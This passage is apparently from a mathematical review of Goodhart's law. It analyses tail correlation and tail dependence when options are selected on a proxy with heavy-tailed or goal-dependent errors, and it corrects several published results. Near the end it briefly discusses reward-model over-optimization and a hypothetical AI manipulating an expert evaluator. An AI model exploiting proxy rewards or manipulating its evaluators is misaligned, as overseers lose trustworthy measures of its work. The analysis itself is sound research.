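Malevergne and Sornette show that the exact formula also holds without normal distributions if the noise is independent of the variable used for selection. Here, this means the goal must equal a multiple of the proxy plus independent noise. A good forecast roughly meets this condition, since the outcome is the forecast plus an error that can't be predicted from it. If the forecasts follow a Student-t distribution, the highest ones remain widely spread out after selection, so k grows without limit and the tail correlation rises to 1.

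The basic model of Goodhart's law instead assumes that the noise is independent of the goal. The two descriptions are equivalent for normal variables, which is why the formula applies to both, but they lead to opposite results for heavy-tailed variables. Of two proxies with the same heavy-tailed scores and the same overall correlation with the goal, one can become more reliable among the top scorers while the other becomes worthless there.

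### Normal errors that are correlated with the goal

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence but keep the normal distributions. Let the goal have variance 1, the error variance ε², and the two a covariance c. Their results for a high threshold t are

average goal ≈ t(1 + c)/(1 + ε² + 2c),

tail correlation ≈ (1 + c)√(1 + ε² + 2c) / (t√(ε² − c²)).

The outcome is still what they call benign Goodhart. The dependence changes only the overall correlation, which becomes (1 + c)/√(1 + ε² + 2c). The exact formula for the tail correlation still applies.

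They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that 1 + c is positive. Without that assumption, selection can do harm. If the error has twice the goal's standard deviation and a correlation of −0.75 with the goal, then 1 + c is −0.5, and selecting for ever higher scores lowers the goal without limit. But the proxy's correlation with the goal over all options is then about −0.35, so measuring that correlation would reveal the problem before optimization starts.

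Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that, for a fixed score threshold, a positive covariance lowers the expected goal and a negative one raises it. The result differs if the selector keeps a fixed fraction of options instead, as the following example with ε = 0.5 shows.

| Covariance c | Expected goal per point of score | Average goal in the top 1% | Correlation in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.94 | 2.31 | 0.48 |
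| 0 | 0.80 | 2.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 2.49 | 0.63 |

A positive covariance makes good options score even higher and bad ones even lower. Each point of score is then worth less, but the ranking is more accurate. This holds as long as c is above −ε². A positive covariance therefore helps people who are filling a fixed number of places from a fixed pool of candidates, because they care about the ranking.

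If ε is below 1 and c is very close to either of its limits, ε or −ε, the error is nearly a multiple of the goal, and so is the proxy. The tail correlation can then be arbitrarily close to 1 in any given top fraction, although it still goes to zero as the fraction shrinks.

### What the sign of the tail correlation means

Let m(t) be the average goal among options that score at least t. A short calculation shows that the covariance of goal and proxy among those options equals

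the integral over all s above t of [m(s) − m(t)] × P(U ≥ s, given U ≥ t).

Each bracket is the change in the average goal if the selector raised the threshold from t to s. The tail correlation is positive if raising the threshold would help on balance and negative if it would hurt, with each possible higher threshold weighted by the share of options that would still pass it. The correlation's size is harder to interpret because it also depends on how widely the goal and the scores vary among the selected options.

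With independent errors, the sign of the correlation follows from the *mean excess* of the error, which is the average amount by which an error exceeds a level x, given that it exceeds x. An option with goal value v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v, and its expected score is then t plus the mean excess at t − v. Better options need smaller errors to pass. If the mean excess shrinks as the level rises, better options therefore overshoot the threshold by more on average, and the correlation is positive.

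For a normal error with standard deviation σ, the mean excess over a high threshold x is about σ²/x, so it shrinks as x rises. For an exponential error it is the same at every threshold, and for a power law with tail index a it is x/(a − 1), which grows with x. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through these cases.

### A uniform goal with exponential or power-law errors

If the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the tail correlation is exactly zero at every threshold of 1 or more. At these thresholds, even the best option needs a positive error to pass. The average overshoot among passing options is then the same at every goal value, because the average amount by which an exponential error exceeds a given level doesn't depend on that level. The average goal among passing options also stays constant as the threshold rises.

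A uniform goal on this range has a variance of 1/12. El-Mhamdi and Hoang multiply by √12 in places where this variance calls for dividing, so their printed constants need correcting. The corrected point at which the correlation reaches zero is

q = (ε/√12)(1 − e^(−√12/ε)),

which is very close to ε/√12 for an accurate proxy. The average goal from then on is about 1 − ε/√12. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation vanishes at the top 14%, where the average goal is 0.86. A correlation of zero here means that selection has already achieved most of the possible gain and can add nothing more.

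If the error follows a power law instead, worse options overshoot by more. Suppose the tail index is 3. An option that needs an error of at least 10 and gets it will have an error of 15 on average, while one that needs 9 will average 13.5. The first option therefore has an expected score half a point higher, although its goal value is one point lower. In general, each extra point of goal value lowers the expected score among the selected options by 1/(a − 1). For small q, the corrected result is

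tail correlation ≈ −q^(1/a) / ((a − 1)ε).

The published formula has an extra factor of √12 in the denominator, so it understates the effect by a factor of about 3.5. The corrected formula holds for any goal whose tail is light enough that its variance among the selected options returns to the original value.

The next table works out the case of a uniform goal, a power-law error with index 3 and an overall correlation of 0.9.

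| Options kept | Tail correlation | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Top 48% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Top 24% | −0.03 | 0.85 |
| Top 12% | −0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 8% | −0.27 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | −0.18 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.01% | −0.05 | 0.57 |
| Top millionth | −0.01 | 0.52 |

The correlation turns negative at about the top quarter of scorers, but the average goal keeps rising until about the top 12%. The two points differ because the correlation at each threshold reflects all higher thresholds together, including distant ones where the goal has fallen most of the way back to its mean. Someone who stopped selecting harder as soon as the correlation reached zero would therefore stop slightly too early. At the strictest threshold in the table, the correlation is almost zero again, and the average goal has lost nearly all of its gain.

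The correlation can dip lower when the proxy is more accurate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate it at the threshold score that even a perfect option can exceed only with more than the smallest possible error. As ε goes to zero, the correlation there approaches the less negative of −1/(a − 1) and −√((a − 2)/(2(a − 1))). This limit is lowest, at −1/2, when the index a is about 3. With that index, the correlation at the threshold is −0.27 for ρ = 0.9 and −0.35 for ρ = 0.99.

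A more accurate proxy delays the damage. One plot uses a power law with index 2.5 and a noise ratio of 1/256, which corresponds to an overall correlation of 0.99999. Near the top one in 2,000, the average goal is almost 1. It falls to 0.75 by about the top one in 25 million and returns to 0.5 in the limit.

### When the goal also follows a power law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider a goal with tail index b and an error with tail index a, both above 2 so that the variances are finite. If the goal has the heavier tail, nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme goal value, and the tail correlation rises to 1. If the error has the heavier tail, they report that the correlation always approaches zero from below, but this is correct only if b exceeds a by more than 1. Their argument for the negative sign relies on this condition, but they omit it from their theorem.

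| Tail indices | Tail correlation as q goes to 0 | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| b < a | rises to 1 | rises without limit |
| b − a between 0 and 1 | falls to 0 from above, like q^((b−a)/(2a)) | rises without limit |
| b − a between 1 and 2 | approaches 0 from below, at the same rate | returns to its original mean |
| b − a above 2 | −q^(1/a)/((a − 1)ε) | returns to its original mean |

The correction removes an apparent paradox. The average goal grows without limit when b − a is below 1, as shown in the earlier results on two power laws. If the correlation stayed negative all the way to the limit, further selection would be harmful while the average goal was still growing.

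The correlation changes sign at b − a = 1 because of two opposing effects. When the error has the heavier tail, most top scorers have a large error and a few have a large goal value instead. Those few exceed the threshold by less on average than the rest, which lowers the correlation. But the largest goal values among them come with very large scores, which raises it. If the error has index 2.5 and the goal has index 3, the second effect is stronger. The correlation is then positive and falls like q^0.1, so selection has to become a thousand times stricter to halve it. If the goal has index 6 instead, the first effect is stronger and the correlation is negative.

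### A rule for when to stop

From these results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a practical warning: it can be counterproductive to keep a fraction of options smaller than

q = √(ρ⁻² − 1),

which is simply the noise ratio ε. With a correlation of 0.9, nobody should be more selective than the top 49% (48%, more exactly). With 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. If this held generally, most uses of proxies would be indefensible. The correlations between citations and expert scores in the British research assessment were at most 0.5, for which the formula gives a limit above 100%.

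The rule comes from the case of a uniform goal and a power-law error, but it is too strict even there because it keeps the dependence on ε and drops the constants. In the example with index 3 and ρ = 0.9, stopping at the top 48% gives an average goal of 0.75. Selecting the top 12% gives 0.89, and even the top 1%, far past the best point, gives 0.77. Dividing by √12 makes the rule much more accurate in this example. The limits become 14% for a correlation of 0.9 and 4% for 0.99, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.9994. With exponential errors, the correlation vanishes at the same corrected limits, but selecting harder then neither raises nor lowers the average goal.

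The rule applies only when the goal is bounded. With normal errors, there is no limit on selection, since the expected goal keeps rising. When the goal and the error both follow power laws, the harmful effect can start much later. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example with indices of 6 for the goal and 2.5 for the error. There, ε is 1/256, but the harmful effect appears only around the top one in 4 million. Their formula for the scale of the error is inverted in this case. If the error had the stated noise ratio, the correlation would turn negative only at around the top one in a trillion. A correlation measured over all options therefore can't determine a safe amount of selection without some knowledge of both tails.

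El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest combining several proxies whose errors are independent. Averaging them reduces the noise ratio, but the average has a tail as heavy as the worst proxy's, so averaging delays the fall in correlation without preventing it. They point to robust statistics as a better approach. For example, the median of three proxies has a huge error only if at least two of them do, which doubles the tail index of a power-law error.

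### An apparent second rise with lognormal errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not find a formula for the average goal when the goal is uniform and the error is lognormal, so they computed it numerically. It seemed to rise, fall, and then rise again to a higher level than before. They called this a "double descent", after a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again. They warned that the computations were noisy and left a proof as an open problem.

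Gui and colleagues proved that lognormal errors eventually return a bounded goal to its original mean, so the second rise cannot last. The shape of the lognormal density also rules out a rise at high scores. The density's decay rate increases up to an error of e^(1−s²), where s is the standard deviation of the error's logarithm, and decreases after that. Once the score exceeds this value by more than 1, every option with that score must have an error in the range where the decay rate is decreasing, so a higher score always means a lower expected goal.

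In the first case they plot, the error has a standard deviation of 0.25 and s is 0.24, so the expected goal can only fall at scores above about 3.6. Computing the tail probabilities accurately gives an average goal of 0.81 at a threshold of 2 and a peak of about 0.85 at a threshold near 3.3. About one option in 27,000 passes that threshold. The average drops to 0.78 at a threshold of 10, 0.57 at 100 and 0.51 at 1,000.

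The second rise is probably a rounding error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated each tail probability by subtracting a number close to one half from one half. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a probability much below 10⁻¹⁶ comes out as zero. The worst options need the largest errors to pass, so their probabilities round to zero first. For a while only the best options still have nonzero probabilities, and the computed average climbs towards 1. Their second check replaced the uniform goal with 10,000 evenly spaced values, which would not help if it used the same subtraction. Rounding would also explain why, when they made the errors smaller, they saw no fall, only a slower rise followed by a faster one. With smaller errors, the tail probabilities drop below 10⁻¹⁶ before the average goal reaches its true peak.

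## The chance that a top-scoring option is among the best

Choosing the option that scores highest on a proxy can capture most of the possible gain in the goal and still almost never find the single best option. Gregory Lewis explained why in his essay *Why the tails come apart* (2015). The tennis players with the fastest serves are very good, but they are not the best players of their time. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average professional basketball player but do not play professionally. One possible explanation is that a useful trait becomes harmful at extremes, so that extreme height, for instance, reduces a player's agility. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but argues that the pattern appears even without them.

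On a plot with proxy score on the horizontal axis and goal value on the vertical axis, the options form a tilted ellipse if both variables are normal. The ellipse is narrower when the correlation is higher. Because it is rounded at the upper right, its rightmost point, which has the highest proxy score, lies below its topmost point, which has the highest goal value. If both variables are measured in standard deviations from their means, the rightmost point is ρ times as high as the topmost one, where ρ is the correlation.

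Lewis also explains this by counting options. Suppose the goal is the sum of two independent normal traits and the proxy measures only one of them. Ten options score +4 on the proxy and 500 score +3. The highest value of the other trait will be about +1.5 among the ten, for a total of 5.5, and about +3 among the 500, for a total of 6. An option that scores +4 has a higher expected total than one that scores +3, but the best option overall is probably one of the 500.

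Lewis concludes that the practical relevance is limited. The charity with the highest estimated effect is probably not the best one, but nobody knows which one is, so the top-ranked charity is still the best choice. The main lesson is to be less confident in it.

Readers of *Why the tails come apart* on the forum LessWrong tried to work out how often the same option comes first on both measures. For two options and normal variables with correlation ρ, the chance is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 67% for ρ = 0.5 and 86% for ρ = 0.9. No one found a formula for more than two options. In one reader's simulations, the same option came first on both measures more than half the time once the correlation exceeded about 0.95. Another reader pointed out that for any correlation below 1, the chance goes to zero as the number of options grows.

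### The tail dependence coefficient

The question is easier to answer for a top fraction of options than for a single winner. The *agreement* between the top fraction q by proxy and the top fraction q by goal is the share of each group that is also in the other. The *tail dependence coefficient* λ is the limit of the agreement as q goes to zero. It lies between 0 and 1, and swapping the proxy and the goal does not change it, because the two groups are the same size.

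Bobbia and Stoev (2026), in *On the optimal prediction of extreme events*, describe λ in terms of alarms. Suppose a system for predicting extreme solar flares raises as many alarms as there are extreme flares. The agreement is then the share of alarms that are correct, and λ is the limit of that share as the flares counted as extreme become rarer.

Agreement depends only on how the options rank, and statisticians describe the relation between two rankings with a *copula*. The copula is the joint distribution of an option's proxy rank and goal rank, each scaled to run from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Each scaled rank is uniformly distributed, whatever the original distribution was. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* (Malevergne and Sornette, 2002) emphasizes that any strictly increasing transformation of either variable leaves the copula, and therefore λ, unchanged. Such a transformation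 can change the correlation. For example, exponentiating both variables of a normal pair with a correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of 2 lowers the correlation to 0.66, but every option keeps its rank. Both variables are now heavy-tailed, yet their copula is still the *Gaussian copula*, the one that belongs to a normal pair.

### Normal pairs

For a normal pair, λ is zero whenever the correlation is below 1. De Carvalho and Ramos trace this result to Sibuya's *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (1960) in their survey, *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (2012).

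The reason is that the required stroke of luck keeps growing. Measure both variables in standard deviations, and let z be the threshold for the top fraction q. An option that scores z has an expected goal value of ρz, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). To be in the top fraction by goal as well, it must beat its expected value by

z√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

of those standard deviations, and this grows in proportion to z. The same expression gives the rate. The chance that a normal variable exceeds x is roughly e^(−x²/2), so the chance of enough luck is roughly e^(−z²(1−ρ)/(2(1+ρ))), while q itself is roughly e^(−z²/2). Therefore, up to logarithmic factors,

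agreement ≈ q^((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)).

The exponent is 1/3 for ρ = 0.5, so on this approximation agreement halves when selection becomes 8 times stricter. For ρ = 0.9 the exponent is 1/19, and agreement halves when selection becomes about 500,000 times stricter. Exact values come from integrating the normal density.

| Options kept | Agreement, ρ = 0.5 | Agreement, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 32% | 69% |
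| Top 1% | 13% | 54% |
| Top 0.01% | 2.3% | 36% |
| Top millionth | 0.4% | 26% |

The power of q alone is too high throughout. For the top 0.01%, it gives 4.6% and 62%. *On heavy-tailed risks under Gaussian copula* (2023) contains a more precise formula, which multiplies the power of q by

(4π ln(1/q))^(−ρ/(1+ρ)) × (1 + ρ)^(3/2)/(1 − ρ)^(1/2).

This brings the estimates down to 2.5% and 54%. The first is close to the exact value, but the second is still far too high, so when the proxy is accurate, it is better to compute the agreement exactly.

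A better proxy can offset stricter selection. *Dynamic Bivariate Normal Copula* (2015) proves that, as the number of options n grows, agreement at the very top stays above zero only if 1 − ρ shrinks at least as fast as 1/ln n, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal. By that result, keeping agreement near one half requires a correlation of about 1 − 0.455/ln n, which is 0.90 for the best of a hundred options, 0.97 for the best of a million and 0.98 for the best of a trillion.

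Statisticians call a pair with λ = 0 *asymptotically independent*, but the term is misleading. If the proxy and the goal were independent, agreement in the top 0.01% would be 0.01%. With ρ = 0.5, agreement is about 230 times that, and the ratio grows without limit as selection gets stricter.

Ledford and Tawn (1996) introduced a second parameter, η, in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values* to describe what λ misses in such cases. As q shrinks, the chance that an option is in both top fractions falls roughly like q^(1/η), so agreement falls like q^(1/η − 1). Independence gives η = 1/2, a normal pair with correlation ρ gives (1 + ρ)/2, and any pair with a positive λ gives 1. De Carvalho and Ramos credit the rescaling 2η − 1 to 1999 work by Coles, Heffernan and Tawn. It equals ρ for a normal pair, so it can be read like a correlation.

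### Student-t pairs

A pair of variables can look much like a normal pair and still have a positive λ. One way to produce a *Student-t pair* is to draw a normal pair with correlation ρ and divide both numbers by the same random quantity. When that quantity happens to be close to zero, both variables become extreme at once. If the pair has ν degrees of freedom,

λ = 2 × P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

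where T follows a Student-t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. *Robust Estimation of Bivariate Tail Dependence Coefficient* (2014) refers readers to Demarta and McNeil's 2005 work for this formula.

With ρ = 0.9 and 3 degrees of freedom, λ is 0.67. Agreement is 73% in the top 10% and 68% in the top 1%, and it hardly changes with stricter selection. Even with ρ = 0, λ is 0.12, because the shared divisor makes the two variables extreme together.

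### Independent errors with power-law tails

The Student-t pair doesn't fit the basic model, because the shared divisor makes the error depend on the goal. In the basic model with power-law tails, λ follows from the principle of the single large jump.

Suppose the goal and the error have the same tail index a, and the error's tail is c times as heavy as the goal's:

P(V > t) ≈ A·t^(−a) and P(X > t) ≈ cA·t^(−a).

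A very high score almost always comes from one very large term, so the two tails add up:

P(U > t) ≈ (1 + c)A·t^(−a).

Of the options above a high threshold, a share 1/(1 + c) got there through a large goal value and a share c/(1 + c) through a large error. An option with a large enough goal value to pass on its own is also in the top fraction by goal, since the threshold for the top fraction q is higher for the proxy than for the goal. An option that passed through its error has an ordinary goal value, which is almost never in the top fraction. Therefore

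λ = 1/(1 + c).

If the goal and the error have equal tails, the chance is one half. Malevergne and Sornette derived the same result for share prices, with the market's return as the goal and the part of a share's return that is independent of the market as the error.

If the tail indices differ, the heavier tail accounts for nearly all the extreme scores, so λ is 1 if the goal's tail is heavier and 0 if the error's is. (Malevergne and Sornette's general formula is right, but their text swaps these two cases.) One of Lewis's readers simulated the first case with a Cauchy proxy and an outcome equal to the proxy plus normal noise. The top options on the two measures stayed aligned, unlike those of a normally distributed pair. The reader added the noise to the outcome instead of the proxy, but this doesn't change λ, which is symmetric.

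Malevergne and Sornette also state that λ is always zero if the variable that corresponds to the goal has a tail lighter than every power law. This is true for a normal goal but not in general. If the goal is exponential with mean 1 and the error is standard normal, then λ is 0.62. The error shifts the threshold by a fixed amount, which changes an exponential tail probability by the same factor however far out the threshold is.

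The limit λ can also apply only to selection far stronger than any realistic case. If the goal and the error have Student-t distributions with the same degrees of freedom, c equals ε^a, where ε is the noise ratio. For an overall correlation of 0.9 and an index of 3, this gives λ = 0.90. As the index rises, λ approaches 1, because ε is below 1 and ε^a shrinks towards zero. This happens even though both distributions get closer to normal, and λ is zero for a normal pair. Malevergne and Sornette explain that the result depends on whether the score or the index is taken to infinity first. With a high index, the distributions follow a power law only at extremely high scores, and at ordinary levels of selection the agreement is close to that of a normal pair.

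### What λ leaves out

When the proxy and goal are jointly normal, λ is zero, even though the expected goal value rises without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger. With ρ = 0.9, only 26% of the options in the top millionth by proxy are also in the top millionth by goal, but the rest fall just short. Of the options in the top 1% by proxy, 54% are in the top 1% by goal and 99% are in the top 10%.

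One of Lewis's readers conjectured that as the number of options grows, the top scorer's chance of being in any fixed top percentage by goal approaches 100%, while its chance of being the very best approaches zero. This is correct when the score and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 and a million options, the top scorer has a 55% chance of being in the top 1% by goal and a chance well below 1% of being the best. With a billion options, its chance of being in the top 1% rises to about 80%.

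A positive λ gives no information about the top scorers that are not among the best. In the power-law model with λ = 0.90, one in ten top scorers ranks high because of a huge error, and its goal value is effectively a random draw from the whole population. About one in twenty top scorers is therefore worse than the median option. A normal pair with ρ = 0.9 has a λ of zero, but under strong selection almost none of its top scorers are worse than the median. The normal pair is therefore better for a selector who needs to avoid bad options.

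The rate at which agreement falls does not determine what happens to the expected goal either. If the error has tail index a and the goal has an index b between a and 2a, agreement falls like q^(b/a − 1). With indices of 2.5 and 3.6, the exponent is 0.44, the same as for a normal pair with a correlation of 0.39. But as selection strengthens, the expected goal rises without limit for the normal pair and returns to its original mean in the power-law model. Agreement depends only on ranks, while the expected goal also depends on how much an option of a given rank is worth.

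### Estimating λ

Since λ is a limit, an evaluator has to infer it from agreement at fractions large enough to contain some data. A Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.9 has a λ of 0, and a Student-t copula with the same ρ and 30 degrees of freedom has a λ of 0.21, but their agreement in the top 1% is similar, at 54% and 56%. An evaluator who knew the true goal value of 10,000 options would have 100 in the top 1% and would have to distinguish 54 matches from 56, with a sampling error of about 5. De Carvalho and Ramos note that one family of formal tests also has trouble, typically rejecting independence even when the data are asymptotically independent.

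The choice of copula matters to banks, which must hold capital against rare years with both many losses and large ones. Ballesteros Gómez, Garrido-Merchán and Pérez-Velasco (2026), in *Bayesian Extreme Value Theory with Hawkes-AR-Gumbel Dependence for Extreme CVaR Estimation*, simulated such losses using a copula with a λ of about 0.59. A model that linked the number and size of losses through a shared normal factor captured some of the dependence at moderate levels but did not improve estimates at extreme ones. Their own model recovered the right answer, but they had generated the data from it, so the exercise shows how a wrong copula affects the estimates but not how to find the right one.

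Malevergne and Sornette calculate λ from the formula instead of counting joint extremes. They first estimate the tails of the market return and of each share's independent part, which uses far more of the data. For daily returns on the New York Stock Exchange from 1962 to 2000, the results agreed well with how often shares had large losses on the market's ten worst days, apart from a bias that they attribute to the crash of October 1987. An evaluator could do the same for a proxy by measuring the tails of the goal and the error separately. But the formula is valid only if the error is independent of the goal, and checking that at the top requires the same scarce data as counting joint extremes.

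Without such an assumption, even near-perfect knowledge of ordinary options may not constrain the extreme tail at all. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, 2026) considers models that differ slightly from a reference model but keep the same distribution for each variable. It proves that however small the permitted difference, the worst case beyond some extreme level is as bad as if nothing were known about how the variables depend on each other. In the paper's application to loans, small departures from a Gaussian copula raised the worst-case estimate of a bank's loss to the full amount it had lent.

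Suppose two proxies both place the correct options in the top 0.1% and rank the other 99.9% identically. One ranks the top group correctly, which gives λ = 1, and the other ranks it in reverse, which gives λ = 0. A random test of 1,000 options would include about one from the top group, but telling the proxies apart requires at least two.

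## When the error depends on the goal

The equation U = V + X holds for any proxy, because X is defined as the difference between the proxy and the goal. The theorems also assume that X is independent of V, and the main objection to them is that real proxies violate this assumption. A reviewer of one of the blog posts that led to the paper by Kwa and colleagues argued that people worry about Goodhart's law because proxies work under ordinary conditions and fail under others. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but in a world with far more inanimate copies of faces than people, they would indicate nothing. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a research proposal fairly, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In both examples, the largest errors occur on particular kinds of bad options.

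Another reader objected to the assumption of independence. The post's authors agreed that it is a strong assumption, but expected similar results under much weaker ones. One suggestion was that a light-tailed error at every goal value might be enough to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. By the time they published the paper, they had found a counterexample to a version of this idea, and they warned that the obvious ways to weaken the assumption make the theorem false. The reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, so they suspect that dependence between the error and the goal explains why optimization has lowered true quality in experiments.

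### Smaller errors can mean smaller gains

In the counterexample, the goal value V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore unbiased at every value of V, and its error is never heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal as 0, but the correct limit is 1. Nearly all extreme scorers come from the noisy middle group, whose average goal value is 0, because an option worth more than 1 can reach a high threshold only if its goal value alone is that high. But selection also operates within the middle group, and because the errors there are normal, it favours options worth close to 1 more strongly as the threshold rises.

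The table compares the counterexample with an independent error that has variance 4 at every goal value.

| Threshold | Expected goal, error only in the middle | Expected goal, same error everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20 |

The corrected limit still supports the paper's warning. Removing the error from the best and worst options makes the proxy more accurate, raising its correlation with the goal from 0.45 to 0.52. This helps at a threshold of 1, but under strong selection it limits the gain to 1, when the gain was previously unlimited. When normal errors are independent, the top scorers are mostly good options that the proxy also overrates. If the proxy stops overrating good options, mediocre options that it still overrates replace them.

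A limit of 1 is still better than the average of 0. *Constructing Goodhart*, a blog post, looks for a model in which optimizing for a slightly wrong target is worse than not optimizing at all. It describes such a model as surprisingly difficult to find, because more optimization still helps on average under many assumptions, including unrelated noise of roughly constant size.

When the error depends on the goal, a small change to the counterexample makes selection help at first and then do harm. Suppose the proxy is noisy only for options worth between −3 and −1 and measures all others perfectly. The correlation between proxy and goal over all options is then 0.78. The top 0.35% by proxy have an average goal value of about 0.5, but the top 0.06% average about −1.0, and the average tends to −1 as selection gets stronger. This happens even though the error is normal and averages zero at every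 goal value.

### The noisiest options win

Gui and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. Suppose the goal has a limited range and the error is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ(v) that varies continuously with the goal value v. If a single goal value has the largest σ, the expected goal value converges to it as the score increases. This holds whether that value is the best possible, the worst possible or somewhere in between.

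The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density that an option worth v has a score of s:

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² + smaller terms.

The first term grows with the square of the score and depends on the option only through its σ. The goal value first appears in the second term, which grows only in proportion to the score. At a high enough score, a difference in σ therefore outweighs any difference in goal value. If every option has the same σ, the first term is the same for all of them, and the second term favours the option with the highest goal value. This explains why the limit is 1 in the counterexample, where all the options in the middle group have the same σ.

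To test the result, Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection with a goal spread evenly between −√3 and √3, so that its mean was 0 and its standard deviation was 1. The error's standard deviation was largest for the best options in one version and for the worst options in the other. In both, it was e² (about 7.4) times as large for the noisiest options as for the least noisy. They ran each version at six overall correlations between proxy and goal, from 0.5 to 0.95, for a total of 12 cases. Each case used 20,000 sets of candidates, with n up to 512.

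When the best options were the noisiest, the average goal was highest at n = 512 in all six cases. When the worst options were the noisiest, four of the six cases showed a clear decline within that range:

| Overall correlation | n with the highest average goal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 32 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | no clear decline by n = 512 |

The declines between the peak and n = 512 ranged from 0.60 to 1.94. Since the goal never exceeds 1.73, the largest decline must have left the average below 0, which is worse than picking at random. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, the theory still predicts a fall to the worst value, but only for larger n.

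Selecting for higher proxy scores can change abruptly from helpful to harmful. With a correlation of 0.8, the error's standard deviation is about 1.5 for the worst options and 0.2 for the best. To score at least 2 on the proxy, one of the worst options needs an error of 2.5 of its standard deviations and one of the best needs 1.3, so the best option is 14 times as likely to succeed. To score at least 3, the worst option needs 3.1 standard deviations and the best needs 6.2, so the worst option is about three million times as likely to succeed. The proxy still ranked pairs of options correctly 83% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning.

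Errors often grow with the size of the quantity measured. If the error is a random percentage of the goal value, its spread is proportional to that value's distance from zero. The outcome of strong selection then depends on which end of the goal's range is further from zero. If the worst possible loss is larger than the best possible gain, strong selection leads to the worst loss. If the two are equal in size, the errors at both ends have the same spread, and the second term in the formula favours the gain. Gui and colleagues saw no decline when they simulated such errors with a symmetric, evenly distributed goal.

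Denrell and Liu made a related argument about people in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012). If skill alone cannot produce the most extreme results, the people who achieve them are mainly those whose performance depends heavily on luck. The top performers can then be less skilled, on average, than those just below them.

### The heaviest tail wins

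Errors with the same standard deviation can have different tails, so equal spreads do not solve the problem. According to Gui and colleagues, the options whose errors have the heaviest tail dominate the extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the options with the largest spread dominate, and the goal value matters only if the spreads are equal too.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang used differences in tails to construct a case in which the expected goal falls without limit. The best possible goal value is 0, and worse values are exponentially rarer, so that the density at v is e^v for v ≤ 0. This gives a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At every goal value the error has mean 0 and the same standard deviation ε, but its power-law tail has index

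a = 3 + 1/(1 − v).

The index is 4 for the best options, 3.5 for options worth −1 and 3.1 for options worth −9. Worse options therefore have slightly heavier tails, and the expected goal goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

Measuring the proxy's correlation with the goal, or the spread of the errors, would not reveal the danger. The error averages zero at every goal value, so it is uncorrelated with the goal, and the correlation between proxy and goal is 1/√(1 + ε²), the same as with independent errors. With ε = 0.1 the correlation is 0.995, yet the expected goal still falls without limit as optimization strengthens.

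However, the expected goal falls extremely slowly. At a high threshold t, an option worth −w has a weight of roughly e^(−w) × t^(−1/(1+w)) among the selected options. The first factor shrinks as w grows because very bad options are rare, while the second grows because their tails are heavier. The product is largest near w = √(ln t) − 1, so the expected goal falls roughly like −√(ln t). Doubling the loss requires raising the threshold to about its fourth power. Although the theorem proves that harm can grow without bound, any realistic amount of selection would do only limited harm in this construction.

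Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a faster collapse. Their goal is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. The chance that the error of an option worth v exceeds x is

exp(−v·((x/η)^a − 1)) for x above η,

where η is the smallest possible error. Good options rarely have large errors, while options worth almost nothing often do. Averaged over all options, the error follows a power law with index a. But for a ≥ 1, the error has a light tail at every fixed positive goal value. The power law arises only from the mixture, which includes options with goal values arbitrarily close to 0. This is another counterexample to the hope that a light tail at each goal value would be enough.

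As the threshold t rises, the expected goal approaches (η/t)^a and so falls to its minimum. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, which independent errors cannot produce. In this formula, a lighter error tail (a larger a) makes the goal fall faster. Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasize this because it reverses the usual pattern for independent errors.

The reversal depends on comparing proxies at the same threshold. The share of options that pass a high threshold is also about (η/t)^a, so the same threshold is much stricter when the tail is lighter. In the limit, the expected goal among the selected fraction q is about q for any tail index. Before the limit, the lighter tail is better, as the following values for η = 1 show.

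| Options kept | Expected goal, index 3 | Expected goal, index 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Top 1% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.0004 | 4.2 |
| Top millionth | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |

Someone who keeps a fixed share of the options should therefore still prefer the lighter tail. The table also shows that a proxy can fail suddenly. With index 4, the top 0.01% of options are worth over four times the average option, but the top millionth are worth practically nothing.

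### Proxies that leave something out

In these constructions, the proxy still overrates options by chance. A proxy can also fail without any randomness, because it leaves out something people care about. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which Kwa and colleagues cite as one reason to expect extreme optimization to reduce the true goal's value.

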